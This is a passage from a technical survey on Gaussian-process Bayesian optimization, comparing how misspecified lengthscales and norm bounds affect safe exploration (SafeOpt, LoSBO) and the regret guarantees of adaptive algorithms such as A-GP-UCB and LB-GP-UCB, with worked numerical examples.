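Shortening the lengthscale by a factor of 4 reduces reach by a factor of 7 in one dimension and about 107 in five. The lemma covers the worst case, so a user who knew more about f could often choose a smaller B.

### The same stall from an overlarge norm bound

An overlarge B can stop exploration even when the lengthscale is good. In the example with θ = 0.1 and grid spacing 0.02, the grid point next to a measured value of 1 fails the test once β exceeds 4.95. The two-bump function from the earlier calculations has norm 1.33, so overestimating its norm fourfold is enough to cause this failure. Fiedler and colleagues warn that SafeOpt can end up "getting stuck" in this way, and they reject using a very conservative norm bound when the true one is unknown. They also doubt that users can tell what "very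 conservative" means here.

The two stalls look the same from the outside because in both, the certified set is small and has stopped growing. The set also looks this way when the neighbouring inputs really are unsafe and the algorithm is right to stop.

### The asymmetry of the two errors

A lengthscale that is too long can lead the algorithm to evaluate an input that crashes the drone or causes a patient pain, which later measurements cannot undo. If the lengthscale is too short and the norm bound is large enough, every evaluation is safe, but the algorithm either needs more evaluations or leaves the user with a poor setting even though a better one could be reached safely. In the second case, the drone would keep flying with its starting gains, which are bad but stable.

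That is a good reason to err on the short side where failures are serious, provided that B goes up as θ goes down. It doesn't determine how short θ should be, and in five dimensions, shortening it by a cautious factor of 4 can already make exploration hopeless. A user whose search has stalled will also want to lengthen θ or lower β, with almost no data to show how far this can go before the certificates become wrong. Some optimization algorithms avoid that decision by starting with a long lengthscale and shortening it as they run, but they then risk the dangerous error, a lengthscale that is too long, at the start.

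## What is proved about shrinking the lengthscale over time

The theorems on shrinking a lengthscale concern ordinary optimization, where there is no safety threshold. The algorithm may evaluate f at any input, and a bad evaluation only adds to the regret. A lengthscale that is too long is still harmful, because the search settles on a mediocre input and misses the maximum. Shortening the lengthscale during the search can prevent this, and three papers prove bounds on the resulting regret.

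### How a long lengthscale hides the maximum

GP-UCB evaluates f where the upper confidence bound μ + βσ is highest. Berkenkamp and colleagues show how it fails on their almost linear function with one bump, which has norm 2 in the squared-exponential space for θ = 0.1. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, plot the function with the top of the bump at x = 0.3 and a lower local maximum at x = 1. Measurements on the linear part make the estimated lengthscale too long. The error band over the bump is then too narrow, and GP-UCB keeps evaluating at x = 1.

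A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let f(x) = x between 0 and 1, plus a bump of height 1.2 and lengthscale 0.05 centred at 0.3. The maximum is about 1.5, on the bump, and the highest value elsewhere is 1, at x = 1. Suppose the algorithm has measured f without noise at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. These values lie almost exactly on a straight line, so they don't reveal the bump. The table gives the model's prediction and upper confidence bound at 0.3, with β = 2.

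| Assumed θ | Mean at 0.3 | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At x = 1 the upper bound is 1, because f has been measured there. With θ = 0.4 the bound at 0.3 is far below 1, so GP-UCB stays near x = 1 and loses about 0.5 in every round, which makes its cumulative regret grow linearly. Halving the lengthscale to 0.2 raises the bound at 0.3 above 1, even though 0.2 is far too long for a bump of lengthscale 0.05. An optimizer can therefore find the maximum with an invalid lengthscale, as long as the lengthscale is short enough that the upper bound at the maximum exceeds the best measured value.

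Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, give a more misleading example. Their function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a broad bump of height 2 and lengthscale 0.1 at x = 0.1, and a narrow one of height 4 and lengthscale 0.01 at x = 0.9. The noise has standard deviation 0.01. The narrow bump rises above the broad one's peak on only 2.4% of the interval. More than 0.035 away from its centre, its contribution is smaller than the noise, so measurements on 93% of the interval provide almost no information about it.

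Changing the estimation method offers little protection. Pramanick and Karvonen's lower bounds for maximum likelihood have counterparts for cross-validation, which picks the lengthscale that best predicts measurements left out of the fit. Those bounds don't prevent an estimate from being too long either. In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) call maximum likelihood brittle because the fitted model may generalize poorly when its assumptions fail, and say engineers often wrongly assume Gaussian processes are immune. Berkenkamp and colleagues conclude that the only way to avoid the trap is to keep exploring until the measurements cover the whole input space.

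### Shrinking towards a known lower limit

Wang and de Freitas choose inputs by a different rule, called expected improvement. It evaluates f where the model gives the largest expected gain over the best posterior mean found so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The user supplies a lower limit θᴸ and an upper limit θᵁ for the lengthscale in each dimension. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

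1. Estimate the lengthscales from the data by any method, but keep them between the two limits.
2. Find the input with the largest expected improvement and evaluate f there.
3. Compare the model's variance at that input, before the evaluation, with the noise variance. If it is lower, add one to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
4. When the counter reaches five, multiply the largest upper limit by a fixed factor such as 0.5. Lower any other upper limit that exceeds the result to the same value, but never below θᴸ. Reset the counter.

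An evaluation where the variance is low provides little information. Five such choices in a row suggest that the search has converged, perhaps to the wrong input. With a fixed lengthscale, such a run is certain to occur eventually. Each evaluation at an input whose variance is at least the noise variance provides at least ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats of information. The total information from the first T evaluations cannot exceed γ_T, so at most 2.9γ_T of them can have variance this high. For the squared-exponential kernel, γ_T grows only like a power of ln T, so nearly all later evaluations have low variance.

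The regret theorem uses γᴸ, the information gain at the lower limit, and C, the product over all dimensions of θᵁ/θᴸ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it gives

$$R_T \lesssim \sqrt{T\,\gamma^L_T}\,\left(\gamma^L_T + C\,\|f\|^2\right)$$

where ‖f‖ is the norm in the space for θᵁ. The algorithm doesn't need to know this norm. In place of a norm bound, it multiplies σ in the expected-improvement formula by a factor whose square grows in proportion to γ, which ensures enough exploration. The result extends Bull's earlier analysis, which had covered expected improvement with estimated lengthscales only for noiseless measurements.

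The theorem has two weaknesses. It assumes that f lies in the space for θᵁ, so it does not bound the regret from rounds before the upper limit has come down far enough. The bound also depends heavily on θᴸ. Wang and de Freitas advise a conservative choice of θᴸ when the user knows little. But for the squared-exponential kernel, making θᴸ shorter by a factor of r multiplies both γᴸ and C by r^d, and the bound by r^(3d/2). In two dimensions, a lower limit ten times shorter than necessary makes the bound 1,000 times larger. Ziomek and colleagues point out that the bound is no better than that of a naive algorithm that uses θᴸ from the first round.

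Without a known lower limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Berkenkamp and colleagues show that the rule amounts to keeping the model's standard deviation σ at the evaluated inputs above a fixed level κ. The usual bound on a round's regret is 2βσ, so the sum of these bounds over T rounds grows at least in proportion to T until the lengthscale reaches its lower limit and stops shrinking, and without a limit exploration never slows down.

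The fixed factor of 0.5 is also worse for high-dimensional problems, because halving every lengthscale multiplies the bound on γ by 2^d. Later heuristics of the same type divide the lengthscales by 2 or by about 1.1, and Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend taking the d-th root of that factor. In five dimensions, a factor of 2 then becomes 1.15, and each cut doubles the bound on γ instead of multiplying it by 32.

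### Shrinking without a lower limit

A-GP-UCB (adaptive GP-UCB), the algorithm that Berkenkamp and colleagues propose, needs neither a lower limit nor a norm bound. It starts from a guess θ₀ and B₀ and changes both according to

$$\theta_t = \frac{\theta_0}{g(t)}, \qquad B_t = b(t)\,g(t)^d\,B_0$$

The growth functions g and b start at 1 and never decrease. Suggested starting values are the diameter of the input space for θ₀ and 1 for B₀. In each round, the algorithm computes the posterior with lengthscale θ_t and evaluates f where the upper bound is highest, using the multiplier

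$$\beta_t = b(t)\,g(t)^d B_0 + 4R\sqrt{I_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here R is the size of the noise, as before, and I_t is the information in the measurements actually taken, computed with the current lengthscale. Suppose that (θ*, B) is a valid pair. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret satisfies

$$R_T \le 2B\,\max\left\{g^{-1}\left(\frac{\theta_0}{\theta^*}\right),\; b^{-1}\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)\right\} + \beta_T\sqrt{C_1\,T\,I_T}$$

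where g⁻¹(4), for example, is the round in which g reaches 4, and C₁ = 8/ln(1 + R⁻²). If the lengthscales differ between dimensions, θ₀/θ* stands for the largest of the ratios.

The two terms correspond to two phases of the run. The pair (θ_t, B_t) may not be valid at first, so the confidence intervals need not contain f and the algorithm may choose poor inputs. Because k(x, x) = 1, the absolute value of f never exceeds its norm, so the regret in any one round is at most 2B. The proof uses this bound for every round until g has reached θ₀/θ* and b has reached B/B₀.

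From then on, the pair stays valid because the spaces are nested and B_t rises at least as fast as Bull's lemma requires. The proof then applies the confidence bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan with a kernel that changes from round to round. The maximum of f is at most the upper bound at the chosen input x_t, because the algorithm chose the input where that bound is highest. f(x_t) is at least the lower bound there. The regret in the round is therefore at most the width of the interval, 2βσ, and the information gain limits the sum of these widths.

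The algorithm doesn't need to detect when the second phase begins, and it can't. It therefore keeps shortening the lengthscale after the pair has become valid, which widens the intervals and leads to more exploration than necessary. The regret remains sublinear only if the lengthscale shrinks slowly enough.

How slowly depends on the information gain. An input space of fixed size contains roughly (1/θ)^d patches that are one lengthscale wide, and the model treats distant patches as nearly independent. Dividing θ by g therefore multiplies the number of things to learn by about g^d. For the squared-exponential kernel Berkenkamp and colleagues prove

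$$\gamma_t(\theta_t) = O\left(g(t)^d\,(\ln t)^{d+1}\right)$$

Their bound for the Matérn kernel has a larger power of g, but Ziomek and colleagues derive a Matérn bound with the same g^d. For ν = 3/2 in one dimension, dividing the lengthscale by 4 then multiplies the bound on γ by 4 instead of 256.

Substituting the squared-exponential bound into the theorem gives, once both growth functions have passed the required values,

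$$R_T = O\left(b\,g^{3d/2}\sqrt{T\,\gamma_T(\theta_0)} \;+\; g^{d}\,\gamma_T(\theta_0)\sqrt{T}\right)$$

with b and g taken at round T. The term with g^(3d/2) combines a factor of g^d from the norm bound with g^(d/2) from the square root of the information gain. The other term comes from the noise.

The factor g^d in the norm bound is larger than necessary. By Bull's lemma, dividing the lengthscale by g raises the norm by a factor of at most g^(d/2), but the proof of Berkenkamp and colleagues uses g^d, the lemma's factor for the squared norm. The theorem remains correct because the larger factor still gives a valid upper bound, and the excess acts like an additional b(t), which helps if B₀ was too small. Using g^(d/2) would reduce the factor g^(3d/2) in the regret bound to g^d. Ziomek and colleagues use g^(d/2).

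### The price of correcting a fourfold overestimate

Suppose θ₀ is four times too long. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention g(t) = b(t) = ln t as a choice that satisfies the conditions of their theorem, provided g stays at 1 for the first two evaluations. Since e⁴ ≈ 54.6, g reaches 4 after 55 evaluations in any dimension. Until then, each round can add up to 2B of regret.

By that time, shrinking has also multiplied the first term of the bound by 4^(3d/2), which is 8 in one dimension and 32,768 in five. A factor of 4^(d/2), or 2 and 32, is unavoidable because an algorithm that started with θ₀/4 would also have the larger information gain. The rest comes from the norm bound. If the norm bound grew by Bull's factor of g^(d/2) instead, the total would be 4^d, which is 4 in one dimension and 1,024 in five.

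The lengthscale continues to shrink after the correction. After 1,000 evaluations ln t is 6.9, and g^(3d/2) is 18 in one dimension and about 2 million in five. Regret cannot exceed 2B per round, so a bound on total regret is useless unless it is below 2BT. Leaving out γ, b and all constants, the first term is (ln T)^(3d/2)·√T, which falls below T after 93 evaluations in one dimension and about 7 × 10²⁶ in five. The algorithm is no-regret in both cases, but in five dimensions the theorem gives no useful bound for any search that someone could run.

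The schedule for b also adds a delay. If the true norm is ten times B₀, b(t) = ln t reaches 10 only after 22,027 evaluations, and the theorem's regret bound includes the maximum regret for each of them.

Faster schedules shorten the first phase, but only some keep the bound sublinear. With g(t) = t^a and a slowly growing b, the first term grows like T^(1/2 + 3da/2), ignoring logarithms, which is sublinear only if a < 1/(3d). The noise term only requires a < 1/(2d), so the norm bound determines the limit on a. The table shows the penalty for reaching g = 4 and the time it takes at a = 1/(3d). Because a must be smaller than this, any allowed schedule of this form takes longer.

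| Dimension | Factor on the first term at g = 4 | Power a must be below | Evaluations until g = 4 at that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/3 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 1/6 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 512 | 1/9 | 262,144 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 1/15 | 1.07 billion |

Powers of t eventually outgrow ln t, but in five dimensions t^(1/15) is only 1.3 after 55 evaluations. With Bull's factor, the condition becomes a < 1/(2d), and the numbers in the last column fall to 16, 256, 4,096 and about a million. Multiplying g by a constant would make the correction happen sooner without changing which powers are admissible. It would also raise the bound, and choosing the constant well requires some idea of how wrong θ₀ is.

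### Setting the pace from the data

A schedule fixed in advance takes no account of how the search is going. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore suggest letting the user specify a curve p(t) that grows more slowly than t, as the amount of regret that is acceptable for the sake of exploration. The algorithm estimates an upper bound on the regret so far, for instance by adding up the interval widths

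$$2\sum_{j=1}^{t} \beta_j\,\sigma_j(x_{j+1})$$

As the search converges, σ at the chosen inputs becomes small and the sum levels off. Once the sum falls below p(t), the algorithm increases g and b until the estimate for the next step matches p(t) again. The functions g and b must never decrease, and capping both with a slowly growing function fixed in advance preserves the sublinear regret guarantee.

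The estimate is an upper bound on the regret only if the intervals contain f, so the user cannot read it as the actual regret. In the bump example, the algorithm with θ = 0.4 would add up very small widths while losing 0.5 per round. The rule still works because these small widths cause the lengthscale to shrink.

Most practitioners estimate lengthscales from the data, and A-GP-UCB can work on top of such an estimate. A common choice is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which weighs the likelihood of the data against a prior belief about the lengthscale. One option is to cap the estimate in each dimension:

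$$\theta_t = \min\left(\theta_t^{\text{MAP}},\; \frac{\theta_0}{g(t)}\right)$$

The alternative is to divide the MAP estimate by g(t) in every dimension. For two inputs with MAP estimates of 0.2 and 5, a starting value θ₀ = 1 for both, and g = 2, the cap gives 0.2 and 0.5, while division gives 0.1 and 2.5. The cap puts all the extra exploration into the direction that looks smoothest. This makes sense if the estimate there is too long, as MAP estimates tend to be, but it wastes evaluations if f does not depend on the second input. The cap multiplies the bound on the information gain by 10 here, and division multiplies it by 4.

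The theory covers both, provided the estimate stays within fixed limits, which an implementation can enforce by truncating it. The regret bound then grows by at most a constant factor. Over a very long run, the choice between them makes no difference, because g drives all lengthscales to zero.

Berkenkamp and colleagues note that users who prefer a constant β of 2 or 3 can still shrink the lengthscale by g(t) to escape local maxima. The regret theorem does not cover this version because its proof requires β to grow with the norm bound.

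### Keeping several lengthscales at once

Ziomek and colleagues object that A-GP-UCB never returns to a longer lengthscale, even if the shorter ones have found nothing new. Their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB (length scale balancing GP-UCB), keeps a set of candidates and adds shorter ones over time. The candidates are

$$\theta_0,\; \theta_0 e^{-1/d},\; \theta_0 e^{-2/d},\; \dots$$

so each step multiplies the bound on the information gain by e in any dimension. A growth function g again sets the pace, but θ₀/g(t) is now only the shortest lengthscale that the algorithm will consider in round t. There are about d·ln g(t) candidates above that limit. The basic version assumes that the user knows a suitable norm bound at θ₀, which it scales up by Bull's factor for each shorter candidate.

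Each candidate θ has a suspected regret bound, the one that GP-UCB would have after n rounds if θ were valid:

$$R^{\theta}(n) = \sqrt{n}\,\left(B_\theta\sqrt{\gamma_n(\theta)} + \gamma_n(\theta)\right)$$

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. For each candidate, count the number n of rounds that have used it so far, and pick the candidate with the smallest R^θ(n + 1).
2. Fit the model to all the data with this lengthscale and evaluate f where the upper confidence bound is highest.
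3. Once every candidate has had at least one round, eliminate those whose results are too poor.
4. Add the next candidate when θ₀/g(t) has fallen to its value.

The choice in step 1 balances the suspected regret of the candidates, so shorter lengthscales get fewer rounds because their bounds grow faster. If γ did not change with n, a lengthscale half as long in one dimension would get one round for every four that the longer one gets.

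Elimination compares what the candidates have earned. If θ is valid, the regret in each of its rounds is at most 2βσ. The average measured value in those rounds plus the average of 2βσ must then be at least the maximum of f, apart from noise. No other candidate can average more than the maximum. The algorithm therefore eliminates θ if

$$\bar y_\theta - \sqrt{\frac{\xi}{n_\theta}} + \overline{2\beta\sigma}_\theta \;<\; \max_{\theta'}\left(\bar y_{\theta'} - \sqrt{\frac{\xi}{n_{\theta'}}}\right)$$

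where bars denote averages over the rounds of one candidate and ξ allows for the noise. Suppose that ξ = 0.04 and a long lengthscale has averaged 0.60 over 100 rounds, with an average 2βσ of 0.10. The left-hand side is 0.60 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.68. A shorter lengthscale has averaged 0.90 over 16 rounds, which gives 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 on the right. The long lengthscale promised to be within 0.10 of the maximum and was not, so it is invalid and drops out.

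With high probability, a valid candidate always passes this test. An invalid one may also pass if its results are no worse than its intervals predict, or if no other candidate has done clearly better. The regret proof still holds because any candidate that passes must have obtained nearly as much reward as a valid one.

Let θ* and B* now be the valid pair with the smallest regret bound, and R*(T) that bound. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

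$$R_T = O\left(B^*\,(t_0+\iota) + (M+\iota)\,\left(R^*(T)+\sqrt{T\,\xi_T}\right)\right)$$

with ι = d·ln g(T) and M = (θ₀/θ*)^d·d·ln(θ₀/θ*). Here t₀ is the round in which the first valid candidate enters the set. Before it, the proof charges the maximum regret, just as for A-GP-UCB. It does the same for every round in which a candidate drops out, and there can be at most about ι of these.

For fixed θ₀ and θ*, only ι grows with T in the factor M + ι. Ziomek and colleagues therefore give the gap between LB-GP-UCB and an algorithm that knows the best lengthscale as a factor of order d·ln g(T). For A-GP-UCB, they give a factor of order g(T)^d, which assumes that the noise term dominates its bound. That is true for g = ln t but not for every faster schedule. After 1,000 evaluations with g = ln t in five dimensions, d·ln g is about 10 and g^d is about 16,000.

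These figures leave out the term M, which Ziomek and colleagues treat as a constant. M reflects the rounds that use long, invalid lengthscales while a valid one is still waiting to be used. For a fourfold overestimate of the lengthscale, M is 5.5 in one dimension and about 7,100 in five. ι stays below M until g reaches 256 in one dimension and 4^1024 in five, so in five dimensions M dominates for any conceivable T.

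A-GP-UCB looks better when the comparison includes this term. If θ₀ is four times too long, A-GP-UCB's noise term is (g/4)^d times that of the best lengthscale, and this factor is still close to 1 when g has just passed 4. Ignoring the constants hidden in both theorems, LB-GP-UCB's factor is smaller only once g exceeds about 37 in one dimension and 24 in five. With g = ln t, reaching even 24 takes more than 10 billion evaluations. A logarithmic gap therefore describes very long runs, and the theorem alone doesn't establish that LB-GP-UCB is better over a few hundred evaluations.

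Its practical advantage is that g can grow much faster, because its bound depends on g only logarithmically. With g = √t, a valid candidate for the fourfold overestimate becomes available after 55 evaluations in one dimension and 17 in five, where the candidates are closer together. With the same g, A-GP-UCB's bound grows faster than T in every dimension. Ziomek and colleagues use growth of this order for both algorithms in their main experiments, so A-GP-UCB has no useful guarantee there.

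An extended version also handles an unknown norm by trying every combination of a lengthscale and a norm bound, with the norm bounds spaced by factors of e. The gap becomes d·ln g(T)·ln b(T), and the neglected constant grows by a further factor at least proportional to the error in the norm. Both versions use the same lengthscale in every dimension, because balancing requires a known bound on the information gain, and Ziomek and colleagues know of none for unequal lengthscales. Both also require a known noise level. If it is unknown, large differences between nearby measurements could come from a short lengthscale or from noise, and learning the lengthscale and noise level together remains an open problem.

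### Results since 2025

Later work has mostly changed the assumptions. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) repeats the criticism that A-GP-UCB has no way to stop shrinking the lengthscale, and describes a successor, PE-GP-UCB (prior-elimination GP-UCB), whose regret bound covers any type of kernel parameter. PE-GP-UCB picks the combination of candidate prior and input with the highest upper confidence bound. The 2025 paper's own method, HP-GP-TS, draws one prior at random, weighted by each candidate's probability given the data, and uses it to choose the next input.

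PE-GP-UCB's analysis assumes that f is a sample from one of a finite list of Gaussian process priors. A prior whose kernel depends only on distance hardly ever produces the difficult case, an almost linear function with a single sharp bump, so a guarantee that holds with high probability over such samples provides little assurance for the bump example.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) assumes that the prior is known and shows that GP-UCB's regret under the squared-exponential kernel is then of order √T·ln T. This raises the standard that adaptive algorithms have to meet, but doesn't help a user who has the wrong lengthscale.

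An algorithm can also keep the wrong model and allow for its error. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) assumes that f differs by at most ε from some function in the kernel's space with norm at most B. Its algorithm splits the input space into regions, fits a separate model in each, and widens the confidence intervals as the possible error builds up. After n evaluations, the regret is of order √(γ_n·n) + nε, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by Bogunovic and Krause has an extra factor of √γ_n on both terms.

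Because of the term nε, the bound does not guarantee that the average regret falls below the order of ε, however long the search runs. That may be acceptable when ε = 0.01. In the bump example, functions of moderate norm and long lengthscale cannot fit the bump at all, so ε is of the same order as the bump's height, and the bound holds even if the search never finds the bump. The user also has to supply ε, which is as hard to know in advance as the lengthscale.

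## Why a regret guarantee does not keep exploration safe

An algorithm that keeps shortening its lengthscale eventually reaches a valid pair, and from then on its error bars contain f with high probability. This isn't enough for safe exploration, because for the rounds before the pair becomes valid, the regret proofs establish only that each evaluation adds at most 2B to the regret. Fiedler and colleagues reject adaptive schemes such as A-GP-UCB for safe exploration because they "might sample unsafe inputs". Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, add that A-GP-UCB doesn't guarantee when its function space will contain f.

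### Averages and single evaluations

A no-regret guarantee means that the average regret R_T/T tends to zero as T grows, whereas a safety guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(x_t) ≥ h in all rounds t.

The two-bump function from the earlier calculations has norm 1.33 for θ* = 0.1. If the lengthscale starts at θ₀ = 0.4 and g(t) = ln t, it reaches 0.1 after 55 evaluations. The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues allows a regret of up to 2.66 for each of them, or 146 in total. Averaged over 1,000 evaluations, this is 0.15 per evaluation, and over 100,000 it is 0.0015. But if one of the first 55 evaluations destroys the drone, later evaluations cannot undo the damage.

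A regret bound does limit the number of unsafe evaluations, though only weakly. Each one costs more than max f − h in regret, so if N_T is their number after T rounds,

$$N_T \le \frac{R_T}{\max f - h}$$

In the example, max f is 1.06 and h is 0, so a regret of 146 allows 138 unsafe evaluations, and all of the first 55 evaluations could be unsafe. The share of unsafe evaluations must tend to zero, but their number can grow without bound. An algorithm that evaluated an unsafe input in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would do so 316 times in 100,000 rounds and could still be no-regret. Conversely, an algorithm that only repeats a safe seed is safe, but its regret grows linearly unless the seed is the optimum.

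Even with a valid pair from the first round, GP-UCB would not be safe, because it may choose an input whose lower confidence bound is far below h.

### Shrinking the lengthscale inside SafeOpt

SafeOpt can still make unsafe evaluations if it uses the lengthscale θ₀/g(t) and evaluates only inputs that the current model certifies as safe. In the example, with θ = 0.4 and β = 2, it may evaluate the input 0.189, where f is −0.64, in its second round, before the schedule has shortened the lengthscale. The user could keep evaluating the seed until the lengthscale is valid, but this requires knowing when that happens, and a user who knows that could start with the shorter lengthscale.

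Two further problems are inferred from the algorithms' rules; the papers do not report them. First, the original SafeOpt intersects intervals across rounds, so it keeps certificates issued under an earlier, longer lengthscale. After the measurement at 0, the model with θ = 0.4 gives an interval from 0.21 to 1.66 at input 0.15, where the true value is −0.5. Suppose the lengthscale later falls to 0.1. With the same data, the new interval runs from −1.57 to 2.22 and contains the true value, but its intersection with the old interval is still 0.21 to 1.66, so the input stays certified. If SafeOpt evaluates it, the intersection becomes empty, which reveals the error only after the unsafe evaluation. The drone variant can withdraw certificates, but it can still make the unsafe evaluation in the second round.

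The other problem is that LB-GP-UCB eliminates lengthscales for low reward, not for unsafe evaluations. Suppose a long lengthscale leads to 19 evaluations with value 1 and one with value −0.64, for an average of about 0.92. If a valid shorter lengthscale has averaged 0.90, also over 20 rounds, the long one passes the elimination test even though the model using it certified an unsafe input as safe.

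A check designed for safety would compare each measurement with the interval that the model predicted for it. With θ = 0.4 and β = 2, the model predicts a value between 0.74 and 1.24 at input 0.05. The true value is 0.59, so a safe evaluation there would show that this pair of θ and β is invalid. At −0.05 the model predicts the same interval, but the true value is 1.02, so an evaluation there would not reveal the error. Safe measurements can therefore show that a lengthscale is too long, but one that passes the check may still be too long.

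### Starting short and lengthening

The reverse plan starts with a short lengthscale and lengthens it when the measurements look smooth. This avoids the early mistakes, provided the first pair is valid. But the plan is useful only if it eventually certifies an input that the short lengthscale does not, and safe data cannot justify that step.

Two functions show why. Return to the stalled search on a grid with spacing 0.02, where the only seed is 0, the measured value is 1 and h = 0. Let the starting pair be (0.025, 3.4), with β = 3.4. The two candidates for the true function are

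$$f_1(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\cdot 0.4^2}\right)$$

$$f_2(x) = 2.88\,k(x,0) - 2.59\,k(x,0.02)$$

where k is the squared-exponential kernel with θ = 0.025. In the space for that lengthscale, f₁ has norm 3.37 and f₂ has norm 2.04, so the starting pair is valid for both. Both functions equal 1 at input 0, the only certified input. At the neighbouring input 0.02, f₁ is 0.999 and f₂ is −0.5.

Measurements at 0 look the same under both functions, regardless of their number or the noise. If a rule lengthens θ enough to certify 0.02 as safe when the truth is f₁, it does so equally often when the truth is f₂, and then the next evaluation may be unsafe. A rule that is safe for both functions can therefore never evaluate 0.02. This applies to maximum likelihood, cross-validation and any other way of estimating θ, because the argument relies only on the data being the same.

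Measuring more inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. Let A be any finite set of measured inputs, x an input outside it, and σ(x) the standard deviation that remains at x when f is known exactly on A. The kernel's space contains a function that is 0 everywhere on A and 1 at x, with norm 1/σ(x). (It is the posterior covariance with x, divided by σ²(x).) Subtracting c times this function from f₁ lowers the value at x by c, leaves every measured value unchanged, and gives a norm of at most

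$$\|f_1\| + \frac{c}{\sigma(x)}$$

The data therefore cannot rule out a drop of size c at x, though a norm bound can if the user knows it in advance. In the example, σ(0.02) is 0.69, so a drop of 1.5 adds at most 2.2 to the norm.

On a continuous domain, the argument works with a Matérn kernel because its function space contains functions that are zero on the whole certified interval and fall below zero beyond it. With the squared-exponential kernel, knowing f exactly on an interval would determine it everywhere, but a finite number of noisy measurements does not give exact values on an interval.

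A sudden drop at the edge of the safe region is realistic. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be least smooth in unsafe areas. Their example is a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a at every step. If the distance starts at 1, after 50,000 steps it is 0.007 for a = 0.9999 and 148 for a = 1.0001. Measurements taken with a below 1 give little warning of this increase.

To rule out f₂, the user needs to know something about the region beyond the certified set. A slope limit is enough here, because f₂ falls by 1.5 over a distance of 0.02. Its slope therefore reaches at least 75, and a user who knows that the slope of f never exceeds 12.6 can reject it. Data from a simulator or a related task can also help if they cover that region. Assuming that f varies at a similar rate everywhere would also favour f₁, but the almost linear function with one bump violates that assumption.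 An optimizer can guard against an unseen bump by exploring the whole input space, as Berkenkamp and colleagues advise, but a safe algorithm may not do that.

### Estimating the norm bound from data

Tokmak and colleagues replace the user's guess for B with an estimate. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's space that fit the measurements up to noise, and sorts them by norm. With their settings, it can discard just under 80 of the largest norms, and it uses the largest one left as B. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can only make B larger. If the norm of f behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the random norms, then with 99% confidence, B is large enough with probability at least 90%.

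They concede that this assumption amounts to a prior on f. They need one because, as the two-function argument shows, whether B is large enough for f₂ depends on how often the random generator produces functions like f₂. An earlier method, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), also estimated the norm from data, but according to the 2025 paper, its guarantees covered only the estimate, not the safety of the resulting algorithm.

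The 2025 method still needs a known lengthscale. The algorithm takes the kernel as an input, the safety theorem assumes that f lies in the kernel's space, and the main experiments fix the lengthscale at 0.1 or 0.2 on inputs scaled between 0 and 1. The lengthscale enters the safety test twice, because the algorithm also uses the kernel and the estimated B to derive its limit on how fast f can change.

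If the lengthscale is too long, estimating B may not help. In the two-bump example with θ = 0.4, the safe measurements at 0 and −0.05 are compatible with a norm as small as 1.03. Adding a measurement at the unsafe input 0.15 raises the smallest compatible norm to 10.9. The random functions may have norms larger than the smallest one compatible with the data, but the algorithm must not take the measurement that would force the estimate up.

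A close approximation to f in the kernel's space is not enough for a safety proof, because it can have an enormous norm, which the confidence multiplier has to cover. Tokmak and colleagues regard the assumption that f itself lies in the space as mostly harmless, because many kernels' spaces contain a close approximation to any continuous function. They also expect their bounds to be reliable in practice if the space is somewhat too large or too small. For a safety proof, Fiedler and colleagues are right to object that belonging to the space is a much stronger requirement than being close to a function in it.

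### Certificates from a slope limit

LoSBO, the Lipschitz-only algorithm described earlier, does not use the model in its safety test. After a measurement y_t at x_t, it certifies every input x for which y_t − E − L·d(x_t, x) ≥ h, where L is a Lipschitz constant of f and E is a bound on the noise. Such an input is safe because f(x_t) is at least y_t − E and f falls by at most L·d(x_t, x) between the two inputs. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO never removes an input from the certified set, but this is harmless here because the certificate depends only on a measurement and two constants, which later changes to the model do not affect.

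The proof also works if the noise bound varies between inputs and rounds, or if any increasing function of distance that starts at zero replaces L·d. Gaussian noise has no finite bound, so with it the guarantee holds only with high probability. Only errors that make f look too high can break the guarantee. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and E = 0.4, the chance of at least one such error larger than E in 100 evaluations is about 0.3%.

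Fiedler and colleagues point out that a safe input with a value just above h can still return a measurement below h, which might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Setting E to twice the noise bound prevents these false alarms but slows exploration. Suppose L = 12.6, the grid spacing is 0.02 and the noise never exceeds 0.1. With E = 0.1, an input needs a true value of at least 0.25 before a measurement there can certify its neighbour as safe, and with E = 0.2 it needs at least 0.35.

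Fiedler and colleagues consider LoSBO's lack of an exploration guarantee acceptable because the user can tune β and the lengthscale during the search without affecting safety. The shrinking schedules could therefore be useful here. LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO for continuous inputs, draws a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around each measured input and evaluates f where the upper confidence bound is highest within these balls. A-GP-UCB's schedule could set the lengthscale in LoS-GP-UCB, but the regret theorem would not carry over directly because it applies to algorithms that can evaluate f anywhere.

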